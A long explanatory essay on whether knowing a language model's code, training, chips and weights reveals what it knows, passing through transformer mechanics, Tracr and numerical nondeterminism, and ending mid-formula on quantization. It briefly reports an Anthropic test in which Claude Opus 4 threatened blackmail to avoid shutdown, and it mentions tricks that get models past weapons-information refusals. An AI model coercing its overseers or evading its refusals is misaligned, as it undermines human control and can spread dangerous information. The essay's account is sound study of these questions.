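# Does Knowing How a Language Model Is Built Tell Us What It Knows?

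## What do people mean when they say we know how a language model works?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. When a user types a question, the program produces a reply piece by piece. The engineers who build a model write its code, choose the text it learns from, and keep a file of every number the finished model uses, so they can examine any part of the system. Some people who have read or written such code conclude that nothing can be hidden inside a language model, because its builders know everything about how it works.

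Others in the field take the opposite view. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Amodei knows what the code looks like, so the disagreement is probably not about what it contains.

### The argument

In steps, the case against hidden knowledge goes like this:

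1. We know the implementation of a language model completely.
2. Whoever knows the implementation of a system completely knows what the system knows.
3. So a language model holds no hidden knowledge.

"Implementation" means a model's program, the hardware that runs it, its training procedure and data, and the numbers that training produced.

Premise 2 sounds right because it is close to the truth for ordinary software. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of AI, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. According to the page, Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence how changing it would alter the program's behaviour. They could do this because they had put the numbers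 there. Nobody put the numbers into a language model that way, and explaining why that matters requires a few terms.

### How a model produces a reply

Language models take in and produce text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns each token of the user's text into a list of numbers and puts those numbers through a long series of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. Almost all current models use a design called the transformer, which arranges the calculations in layers, each working on the output of the one below.

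A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, which are easy to confuse. The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers the program multiplies by. Training sets them, and they are stored in the model's file and stay the same for every user and every question. The *activations* are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input. A question about bees and a question about Dallas produce different activations, but the weights are the same for both. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay guide to research on the insides of models, the person whose computer runs the model can see all of these numbers, but a modern model has trillions of weights, and their arrangement looks like nonsense.

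After the last layer, the program has a score, called a *logit*, for every token it could write next. It turns these scores into probabilities, picks a token (usually with a little randomness), adds it to the text and repeats the process.

*Training* is the process that sets the weights. They start out as random numbers, and no person decides at any stage what a particular weight should be. The program takes a stretch of real text and scores the candidates for the next token. Gradient descent then calculates whether a slightly higher or slightly lower value of each weight would have given the real next token a better score, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After an enormous number of these shifts, the model predicts text well. A later round, post-training, turns it into a chatbot using example conversations and rewards for replies that people or automatic checks rate highly.

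### Three readings of "implementation"

On the narrowest reading, the implementation is the code that defines the model's layers and runs them. Premise 1 holds on this reading. The blogger SE Gyges notes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that much of this code is on the internet and that anyone dedicated enough can read it. Premise 2 then becomes the claim that the code determines what the model knows. We can test this claim by looking at what the code fixes and what it leaves open.

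In a broader sense, knowing how a language model works also includes knowing its training data and training procedure. Someone who knows all of this has the full recipe for the model, but not the trained model itself. The test is whether that person could predict from the recipe what the trained model would know.

On the widest reading, knowing how a language model works means knowing everything about it, including the hardware and every weight. Premise 2 looks strongest on this reading, since whatever the model knows must lie somewhere in what the person has. But premise 1 becomes ambiguous, because "knowing" the weights could mean having a copy of them or understanding what they do. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* puts the file size of an advanced model in the terabytes and doubts that anyone could reduce the model's behaviour to a one-paragraph explanation.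 It argues that if someone could, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. So we still need to test whether people who have all the weights can tell from them what the model knows.

Passing one of these tests is little evidence of passing the other two, and an argument that draws premise 1 from the code and premise 2 from the weights changes the subject partway through. People who audit AI systems already distinguish these parts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024), a paper on outside audits, separates auditors who can only query a model from those who can also examine its weights and activations, and treats information about code and training methods as another kind of access. It groups code and training methods together, so its categories differ slightly from the ones above. Its main claim is that what an audit can achieve depends on which kinds of access the auditor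 gets.

### Three things "hidden" can mean

Something can be hidden in the sense that a model's developers do not know about it. For example, nobody taught language models a method for adding numbers, and researchers had to examine the models' internals to find the one they use. According to Gyges's account of the findings, models appear to represent whole numbers as positions on a circle or helix and to add by rotating from one to the next. When asked how it got its answer, a model will describe carrying digits, as children learn to do at school. But knowledge hidden from developers is not necessarily hidden from everyone else. A model may know a lot about a subject that no one at the company thought to test, and the first user who asks about it will find out.

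A model can also have *hidden knowledge*, which in this discussion means something it encodes but does not reveal in its ordinary answers. Researchers have given the term a stricter definition so that they can measure it. If Anyone Builds It describes a possible example from the research lab Transluce. When asked which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered 9.11. The researchers found that some of the strongest activations at that moment usually went with calendar dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. For dates and verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. This is weak evidence that the model had known the answer all along, because the question has only two possible answers, and anything that stops the model from giving the wrong one is likely to make it give the right one.

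A model may also withhold information because its training or instructions lead it to. I will call this *concealed knowledge*, which is a kind of hidden knowledge. Amodei describes a common example, in which developers try to stop their models from sharing information about biological or cyber weapons, but there are a huge number of ways to trick a model into answering anyway, and the only way to discover one is to try it. These tricks work because the information is already in the model. The model doesn't need wishes or a plan to conceal knowledge, because the intent can belong entirely to the people who trained it to refuse.

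If both premises were true, nothing a model knows could be hidden from the people who know its implementation. But the model might still encode a fact that never shows up in its answers. Its developers could read that fact off the weights without its users ever knowing about it. So the premises don't support the usual conclusion that a model holds no hidden knowledge.

### The "black box" letters of 2023

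The strongest version of premise 1 has reached two governments. In the autumn of 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) organised a letter to President Biden against restrictions on open-source AI. *Open Source AI* (McNamara, 2023), a blog post of 3 November, already mentions it. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. The letter said that advocates of safety rules often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, meaning that nobody can see the logic behind a model's conclusions, but that recent advancements had "resolved this issue".

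Andreessen Horowitz made the same claim in *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023), a general partner of the firm, told a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023 that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". The Lords evidence shares whole passages with Casado's statement, with "the U.K." mostly replacing "America", so these were hardly three independent judgements.

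Casado makes his claim about the black box in a paragraph on the security of open-source software. He argues that thousands or millions of people "pore over each line" of open code and so find the flaws. That is a fair point about programs, but nobody wrote a language model's weights as lines of code, and reading the code does not reveal them. Casado says the industry has closed this gap, but he doesn't name any of the advances.

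Researchers who work on the problem sharply criticized the statement. Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations a trained network has learned. He thought almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and he did not think an honest misreading could explain it. *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024), a post by an interpretability researcher, suggested that Anthropic's publicity for its results had fed the misconception. A commenter replied that the right conclusion was "a16z are making bald faced lies to major governments". scasper conceded that Anthropic's researchers do a good job of saying how much remains to be done, but still wanted to know where the idea had come from. If it came from Anthropic's October 2023 work, it went far beyond the findings, which were readable patterns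 in a small, single-layer model.

At least two of the claim's backers have since said it was false. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", adding that he did not care much about the issue. Casado, when pressed, acknowledged that it was not true. *If Anyone Builds It*, whose authors are critical of the firm, reports both admissions and adds that, as far as they know, neither the firm nor any signatory has asked either government to correct the record. The episode is therefore poor evidence that experts ever believed we understood how these models work inside, but it does show that the idea sounded plausible enough for people with technical reputations to sign without checking.

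### What the better-informed disagree about

Amodei writes in a footnote that developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm, but the model's "actual cognitive mechanisms emerge organically from these ingredients". He compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species and puts up the trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. Elsewhere in the essay he is less exact, calling the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which sounds like a denial of premise 1 on every reading.

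Gyges draws nearly the same line but starts with what people do understand. They could not have written the code without knowing what a network consists of (stacks of matrices, which are grids of numbers), how gradient descent trains it, and what it is being trained to do. Gyges even accepts the description of a language model as glorified autocomplete. But nobody understands the trained model in any depth. A model asked for a poem about bees may well produce one that scans, but nobody could have predicted which poem by reading the training code, and nobody can trace afterwards exactly how the matrices produced it. Gyges says that calling the model "just statistics" is correct but misleading, because most people picture one or two numbers rather than billions of connected ones.

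Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, objects to this emphasis: "We know how LLMs work". He was answering a column published the same month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* of June 2025, which cited a test of Claude Opus 4 as a sign that even the makers cannot say why their models do what they do. Anthropic had placed the model in a fictional office, where emails revealed that an engineer meant to shut it down and seemed to be having an affair, and the model threatened blackmail 84% of the time. The testers had written a scenario that left two options, blackmail or shutdown, and the model continued it with text that suited the scenario. Salvaggio suspects that companies benefit from seeming mysterious, and Amodei does have a commercial interest.

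Salvaggio's account explains why blackmail occurred at all, but nobody could have used it to calculate the 84% rate beforehand, and it doesn't explain what was different in the other 16%. He more or less concedes this. He writes that how a model draws particular correlations out of its training data "remains opaque", and he agrees that Amodei's remark is accurate about the connections inside the network. But he objects to treating that opacity as ignorance of how the systems work.

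A more recent statement for the "understood" side is SignalFire's June 2026 blog post, *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* It credits researchers with "a complete understanding of the fundamental building blocks of language models" and compares them to chemists who know how molecules interact. That is premise 1, on the first reading and part of the second. The post then abandons premise 2 by describing a gap between understanding a transformer's individual operations and understanding what a trained model knows. An investment firm's blog post carries no special authority, but it is telling that even such a confident claim of understanding does not extend to what the model knows.

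Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that every leading lab now has a team whose job is to find out what its models are doing inside. Google DeepMind says its tools are for finding "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state". The labs already have the code, training data and weights for their models, so their need for these teams also suggests that having all of that is not the same as knowing what a model knows. The answers may still all be in the weights, and the teams may only lack the tools to get them out.

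## What does a transformer's code specify, and what does it leave open?

The code is the only part of a language model that people wrote line by line. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spent about ten years trying to reduce language models to their essentials. In February 2026 he published microgpt, a 200-line Python file that trains and runs a small GPT, the kind of transformer behind ChatGPT. It learns from a list of about 32,000 first names and then makes up new ones, such as "kamon" and "vialan".

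In *microgpt*, his guide to the program, Karpathy writes that production models add many things but that none of them alters the core algorithm. He says that whether such a model understands anything is a philosophical question, but that "the mechanism is fully contained in the 200 lines above". This strongly supports Premise 1 on its narrowest reading. But he also calls the parameters "the knowledge of the model", and the 200 lines contain instructions for producing parameters, not the parameters themselves.

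### From one token to the next

In microgpt every letter is a token. One extra token marks where a name begins and ends, so there are 27 tokens in all. Suppose the program has processed "emm" and has to choose the next letter.

**Token to vector.** The program has a table E with a row of 16 numbers for each token, and a table P with a row of 16 numbers for each position in the name. It looks up the row for "m" and the row for the current position, and adds them:

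```
x = E[token] + P[position]
```

The result, x, is a vector, or list of numbers. The code sets the size of both tables, and training fills in the numbers.

**Attention.** This is the only step in which information from earlier tokens can reach the current one. The program multiplies x by three grids of weights and gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It has already calculated keys and values for the earlier tokens and kept them. To compare the current query with a key, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, and turns them into shares that add up to 1 with a function that mathematicians call softmax:

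```
softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)
```

If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, their shares would be 0.88 and 0.12. The program then adds up the values in those proportions. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole step is:

```
Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V
```

When a program processes a whole text at once, it also blocks the scores for later tokens, so the model can't use the token it is supposed to predict. A model usually runs several copies of this step in parallel (microgpt runs four). Each copy is called an attention head and has its own weights.

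As an example of what attention might do, Karpathy says that at the second "m" of "emma", the query might match the keys of recent vowels, which would bring information about the "e" to the current position. He is right to say "might", because the code contains nothing about vowels, and a query will match their keys only if training happens to give the grids suitable values.

**Residual addition.** The program adds the result of attention to x and does not replace x with it, so whatever x already held is still available to later steps:

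```
x ← x + attention(x)
```

**Feed-forward layer.** This step works on each token separately. The program multiplies x by a grid W₁ that expands it from 16 numbers to 64, sets every negative number to zero, and multiplies by a second grid W₂ that shrinks it back to 16. Then it adds the result to x again:

```
x ← x + W₂ · max(0, W₁x)
```

Attention and the feed-forward step together make up one layer. microgpt has a single layer, while the versions of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, have between 12 and 48. Every layer has its own weights. (The program also rescales x before each step to keep the numbers from growing or shrinking too much.)

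**Logits and sampling.** A last grid turns x into 27 logits, one for each token. The program divides them by a setting T, the temperature, and applies softmax to get probabilities:

```
logits = W_out · x
p = softmax(logits / T)
```

A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and a high one makes unlikely tokens more probable. The program draws a token according to these probabilities and repeats the process until it draws the token that ends the name.

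A patient person could work through these steps in microgpt with a pocket calculator, but almost every step multiplies by a grid of numbers whose values the code doesn't specify.

### The training loop

microgpt starts with random weights and repeats the same procedure 1,000 times. It takes a name from the list, runs the calculation above at each position, and checks what probability the model gave to the letter that really comes next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

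```
L = −log p(next token)
```

This is the cross-entropy loss. It is zero if the model gave the right letter a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The program averages it over the letters of the name.

Next it calculates the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change if a given weight were slightly larger. Karpathy illustrates this with the formula L = ab + a, where a is 2 and b is 3, so that L is 8. If a goes up by 0.001, L goes up by about 0.004, so the gradient for a is 4, and anyone who wants a lower L should make a smaller. Training does this for every weight at once:

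```
w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w
```

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The actual program uses Adam, a refinement of this rule that keeps running averages of recent gradients.

Over the 1,000 steps, the loss falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37. A model that gives all 27 tokens the same chance, just under 4% each, has a loss of 3.3. A loss of 2.37 corresponds to a typical probability of about 9% on the right token. The model is still weak, but Karpathy says its weights capture regularities, for example that names often start with a consonant, that "q" and "u" tend to go together, and that three consonants in a row are rare.

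None of those regularities is in the code, which is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. Training changes what the model knows about names, so the code alone doesn't determine what it knows. Karpathy also points out that anyone can replace the list of names with city names, Pokémon names or short poems, and the program will learn to produce those instead, with no other change to the code.

The training loop specifies the objective, which is to predict the next token, but this doesn't settle whether a model has abilities like reasoning. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so can't reason. They point out that this inference ignores post-training, which adds other objectives, and that it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description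 of what the system does. For example, a model trained only to predict text may learn to translate, although nobody gave it translation as a goal. They conclude that nobody can reliably predict all of a model's abilities before training it. Their argument doesn't show that models do reason.

### France and Italy

A much smaller model makes it easier to see what the code leaves to the weights. It has two possible inputs, France and Italy, and two possible outputs, Paris and Rome. Its only weights are these four:

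| | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|
| France | 5 | 0 |
| Italy | 0 | 5 |

The program looks up the row for the country, treats the two numbers in it as logits and applies softmax. For France the logits are 5 and 0, so Paris gets a probability of 99.3%. Rome gets the same probability for Italy.

Now exchange the rows:

| | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 5 |
| Italy | 5 | 0 |

The program's code is unchanged, but it now returns Rome for France and Paris for Italy. Someone who had read only the code would know that the model maps inputs to outputs, and perhaps countries to cities, but could not tell which of the two versions was running.

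Training can produce either version. Suppose all four weights start at zero, so both cities have a probability of 50%, and the first example pairs France with Paris. With η set to 1, the update adds 0.5 to the France–Paris weight and subtracts 0.5 from the France–Rome weight, which raises the probability of Paris to 73%. A second pass over the same example raises it to 82%. If the example had paired France with Rome, the same code would have produced the same percentages for Rome.

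In microgpt, too, if someone swapped the rows for "a" and "o" in the final grid, each letter would get the other's logit. The program would still run without an error, because nothing in it can check which row should belong to which letter.

Anyone who looks at the toy model's table can see what the model knows, which is an obvious objection to the example. But the table contains the model's weights, so the objection relies on the widest reading of "implementation". The toy model is also unusually easy to read, because each weight stands for one pairing of a country with a city and is labeled with that pairing.

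### How much do real programs leave open?

The toy model leaves four numbers open and microgpt leaves 4,192. The smallest GPT-2 has 124,439,808 weights, yet a program that trains it need not be much longer. nanoGPT (Karpathy, 2022) defines the model in 330 lines of Python and trains it with another 336. Those lines rely on PyTorch, a large library of mathematical routines. But Karpathy's later project *llm.c* trains the same model without PyTorch in about 1,000 lines of C, which suggests that the important part of the program isn't in the library.

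Running a finished GPT-2 takes even less code. Carlini's program in *chat gpt 2 in c* is about 3,000 bytes, of which the transformer itself takes up 600. The weights are in a separate file. For the smallest GPT-2, they take up about 500 million bytes, at four bytes each.

| Program | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's microgpt | 200 lines of Python | 4,192 |
| Karpathy's nanoGPT | 666 lines of Python, plus PyTorch | 124 million to 1.558 billion |
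| *llm.c*, simplest version | about 1,000 lines of C | 124,439,808 |

Larger systems need more code. *nanochat*, Karpathy's program for building a complete ChatGPT-style chatbot, including the web page where users type, has about 8,000 lines (Willison, 2025). Companies that serve millions of users need far more, mostly to spread the work over many chips. But the number of weights grows much faster than the amount of code. Karpathy puts modern models at hundreds of billions of weights, and other estimates run into the trillions.

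The code does determine exactly how many weights the model has. In the smallest GPT-2, x has 768 numbers, and each layer needs about 12 × 768² weights, or 7.1 million. Twelve layers make 85 million. The token table adds 50,257 × 768, or 38.6 million, and the position table and a few small items make up the rest. With the settings changed to 48 layers, 25 heads and a width of 1,600, the same nanoGPT file defines the largest GPT-2, which has 1.558 billion weights.

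The mismatch in size doesn't prove much on its own. A few lines of code can print a million digits of pi, and someone who understood those lines would in a sense already have all the digits. A language model's code, by contrast, doesn't determine its weights. The microgpt script has to download a list of names before it can learn anything about names. With that list, the random starting values and enough time, someone could repeat the training and arrive at the weights, but they would be using the data as well as the code.

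### One architecture, many algorithms

The code could leave open which facts a model stores and still fix the method it uses. Perhaps every transformer looks up stored associations much as the toy does, and training changes only what is stored. Researchers can test this directly by choosing an algorithm themselves and writing it into the weights.

*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language in which a programmer can write an algorithm without setting any weights. Its operations correspond roughly to the steps of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes each item in a sequence separately, as the feed-forward layer does. A select operation marks which positions should supply information to which others, and an aggregate operation averages over the marked positions. Together, select and aggregate correspond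 to an attention head.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) then introduced a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights without training data or gradient descent. The compiler lists the operations in the program and computes what values each one can produce. It turns each operation into a ready-made piece of network, such as a feed-forward block that works as a lookup table, and assigns the pieces to layers in the right order. Finally, it reserves a separate part of x for each variable and writes out the matrices.

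One of their programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, a feed-forward layer writes a 1 into the vector for every letter "x" and a 0 for any other letter. An attention head then averages the ones and zeros for all the letters so far, which gives the fraction. Twelve of the vector's 14 numbers hold the input, and the other two hold the program's variables.

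Another of their programs sorts numbers. Given 30, 10 and 20, the first attention and feed-forward layers count how many of the numbers are smaller than each one, which gives 2, 0 and 1. Each count is its number's position in the sorted list, and a second attention layer moves the numbers there. Lindner and colleagues also compiled a program that checks whether brackets balance, and they compiled versions of every task in *Thinking Like Transformers*.

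So a transformer that counts letters and a transformer that sorts numbers can run on the same code. These two have the same number of layers, but Tracr fits the depth and width of each model to its program, so other pairs can differ. Adding unused layers and unused positions in x to the smaller model, with all their weights set to zero, gives both models the same shape. Tracr's models already contain layers that do nothing, because the architecture requires attention and feed-forward steps to alternate. They also leave out the rescaling step, so they differ slightly from the transformers that companies train.

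The compiled models show what the code permits, but they aren't evidence of what training produces. Lindner and colleagues say that their models are not necessarily realistic. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that the researchers who developed RASP trained transformers on several tasks and compared their attention patterns with those of RASP programs for the same tasks. The match varied, and for reversing a sequence it was only partial. So even someone who knows the code and the task can't be sure which method a trained model uses.

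Researchers built Tracr to test tools for explaining transformers. They usually can't check an explanation of a trained transformer, because nobody knows what program it has learned. Tracr compiles a known program into a transformer, so they can run their tools on the model and compare the explanation with that program. Deep Blue's engineers could likewise explain its numbers because they had put them there. The need for such a test also suggests that reading a transformer's code doesn't reveal its algorithm.

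Some researchers have tried to recover the program a transformer has learned. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes a restricted kind of transformer, designed by Friedman and colleagues, whose weights can be translated into Python. Because of the restrictions, the model struggles with long inputs and with learning economical programs.

### What does the code rule out?

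The code leaves a great deal open, but it sets some limits that hold whatever the weights are, and some of these limits rule out particular kinds of hidden knowledge.

One limit is the length of the context, the text a model can take into account at one time. nanoGPT's standard settings give it a table of 1,024 positions. The model code stops with an error if the input is any longer, and the code that generates text avoids this by cutting off the oldest tokens. If a user mentions her name and the conversation continues for another 1,024 tokens, the name is no longer in the input, and the model can't use it unless the remaining text repeats it or hints at it. Karpathy notes that modern models usually replace the position table with other schemes. Their limits are much higher and may come from a setting in the software, but a token the software doesn't pass to the model can't affect the answer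 directly.

The code also fixes how much calculation goes into each token. Karpathy estimates in his notes to nanoGPT that the smallest GPT-2 needs about 285 million arithmetic operations per token when the context is full. The amount depends on the length of the text, because attention compares each token with the earlier ones. It doesn't depend on how hard the question is, so at a given length the model does as much calculation to write "the" as to write the answer to a multiplication.

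The number of consecutive steps a model can carry out matters more for hidden knowledge. Attention in a given layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, for earlier tokens as well as the current one. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the model has layers, the model has to pass intermediate results through the tokens it writes. A 12-layer model therefore can't carry out hundreds of consecutive steps without writing out intermediate results, though it may have memorised the answer or found a shorter method.

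RASP makes this limit easier to work with. *Thinking Like Transformers* shows how to find the minimum number of layers that a given RASP program requires, and its experiments found that RASP helps predict how many layers and heads a transformer needs to learn a task. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) explains that RASP allows only operations that can run in parallel, because transformers work that way, and that transformers can easily represent functions with short RASP programs. Millière and Buckner also accept that we can answer some questions before anyone trains a model. They cite proofs that particular transformer designs cannot solve certain problems, but note that changing the architecture or how people run the model can lift such a limit. Letting a model write out its working is one such change.

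Finally, the code shows where a model can store things. Karpathy describes the model as a "stateless function", meaning that running it doesn't change the model itself. During generation, the program stores the keys and values of the tokens so far, but microgpt empties this store before it starts each new name. The weights also stay fixed after training. So once microgpt has produced "kamon", it has no record of that name when it begins the next one.

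The same holds for a large model that runs on its own. It retains nothing from last week's conversation, so it can't contain a secret that a user told it then. We can rule out this kind of hidden knowledge from the code alone, without inspecting the weights.

But a commercial chatbot is usually more than a bare model. The company may save notes from old conversations and insert them into new ones, or connect the model to a search engine or a folder of files. Ruling out a memory means reading the code for those parts too. The company may also train the next version of the model on old conversations, which could leave something from them in the weights. So the code of a bare model can show that it has no record of what a user typed last week, but not whether it learned that user's home address from a web page during training.

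## Do the chips and the arithmetic change what a model knows?

In its broadest sense, "implementation" includes the hardware. Most language models run on GPUs, chips that do thousands of multiplications at once, and some run on similar chips such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. These chips round numbers and change the order in which they add them, in ways that are not part of a transformer's formulas. This sometimes changes the answer a user gets, but it is less clear that it changes what the model knows.

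### From formula to chip

The weights sit in the GPU's memory, and for each new token the chip has to move them to the circuits that do the multiplying. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain that moving the weights, more than the arithmetic, usually limits how fast a model can generate text. Most companies store each weight in 16 bits instead of 32 because this halves the amount of data to move.

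A GPU splits each large matrix product among its many processing units, or cores. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of a product with 1,024 rows and columns. The program that runs the multiplication, called a kernel, cuts the result into 64 blocks of 128 by 128 and gives each block to a different core. If that leaves too many cores idle, the kernel can also split each sum between two cores, which each add half of the terms, and then combine the subtotals. Both methods would give the same result in exact arithmetic, but chips round numbers as they add, so the results can differ.

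A computer keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because there is no room for the rest of 1253.4. This makes the order of addition matter:

```
(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1
```

In the first line, 0.1 is so small compared with 10²⁰ that rounding removes it before the subtraction. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines Lab also took eight numbers that should add up to zero and summed them in random orders. It got 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

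Language models are more exposed to this than most software because they use 16-bit numbers. The most common format, BF16, uses only 7 bits for the digits after the first, compared with 10 in FP16, another 16-bit format, and 23 in the 32-bit format FP32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that both 16-bit formats round 1.00012 to exactly 1.

### Why the same prompt can get different answers

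The same prompt often gets different answers at temperature zero, even though the program always takes the token with the highest logit rather than choosing at random.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that a prompt's logits can vary because the server's batch size varies. A server processes several people's prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The way the kernel splits its sums depends partly on batch size, so a prompt can get slightly different logits at a busy moment than at a quiet one. A common explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the chip adds their results in an unpredictable order too. The lab argues that this is mostly wrong, because a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times produces exactly the same bits each time.

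To see how much this matters, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the lab switched to kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, these kernels took 42 seconds to do work that otherwise took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, have since built on these kernels.

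Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are true. It would be odd to say the model knew one birthplace in 992 runs and a different one in the other 8.

The content of other users' requests in the same batch usually doesn't affect a model's answer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found no such effect in any of its experiments. It also reports results that were identical down to the last bit whenever the type of chip, the software, the number format and the way the model was divided among chips stayed the same. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a possible exception. Some models send each token through only part of their weights, and which part they use can depend on the other requests in the batch.

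### Near-ties

A rounding difference can change the chosen token only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, counted how often batching changes a model's choice of next token. They ran a small model through 32,640 choices, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. In FP16, batching changed 62 choices, all among the 1,405 in which the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. In a separate comparison of number formats, batching changed 320 choices in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. They also found that the same operations on an Apple chip gave identical results with and without batching, so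 the differences come from how people write kernels and aren't an unavoidable result of rounding.

One changed token can alter everything after it, because the model chooses each token based on the text so far. Two versions of a reply can therefore differ more than the calculations that produced them. Karvonen and colleagues recomputed models' replies one token at a time, with the same random seed, and over 98% of the tokens matched. But even if each token had a 99.9% chance of matching, independent of the others, a 1,000-token reply would have only about a 37% chance of coming out identical.

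### The same weights on different chips

Cooper and colleagues ran three models at temperature zero on three types of NVIDIA GPU, the A100, L40S and H100. For between 31% and 100% of the problems, depending on the model and the test, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs. The chips' multiplication units round differently from one generation to the next, and NVIDIA doesn't document how. Moving to another GPU typically shifted the gap between the top two logits by about 0.06, and about 1% of the models' choices had a gap of less than 0.1.

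However, those figures count any difference in wording, which is a poor measure of knowledge. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) ran one small model on two GPUs and got different tokens in about 58% of calls, but the model's accuracy on the two GPUs differed by at most one percentage point in every configuration. The two GPUs had the same basic design, so this was a fairly mild test.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) used the same chip throughout and switched between BF16 and FP16. The model Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text for only 26.2% of a set of programming tasks. But for 97.6% of the tasks, the two versions of the program either both passed the tests or both failed. The model solves about half of these tasks, so the agreement doesn't come only from shared failures.

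Answers to maths problems are less stable. With the same model and the same change of format, 19% of the answers to a set of school maths problems went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight reasoning model on a maths competition, AIME'24, with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in BF16 and didn't vary in FP32. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three of them, and on a set of 500 maths problems the same model varied by only about one point. Individual answers still change, because a long solution has many chances for a near-tie, and one different token early on can change the rest of the working. A fact stated in a few words is probably much less likely to change.

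So a model keeps most of its knowledge when its weights run on another chip. Someone who knows everything about the H100 knows how it rounds, but not whether the model running on it gives Paris or Rome as the capital of France, because the chip can run either toy model. Including the hardware in the implementation, along with the code, therefore adds little support to the claim that whoever knows the implementation knows what the model knows.

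### When a correct answer gets lost on the way out

Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case where it fell short. In December 2024, its engineers discovered that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, because some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, and these could rank different tokens first. The weights had not changed and still gave the dropped token a high score, but it never reached the user.

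The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed another bug. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anyone who had judged the model's knowledge by its answers on the affected servers would have underestimated what it knew.

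### Storing the weights with fewer bits

Changing the chip leaves the weights alone, but quantization changes them. It means storing each weight with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory and usually runs faster. Going from 32 bits per weight to 4 would shrink the smallest GPT-2 from 500 million bytes to about 62 million. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the formula for the simplest version:

```
Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2ᴺ
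Q(w) = Δ · round((w − w_min) / Δ) + w_min
```

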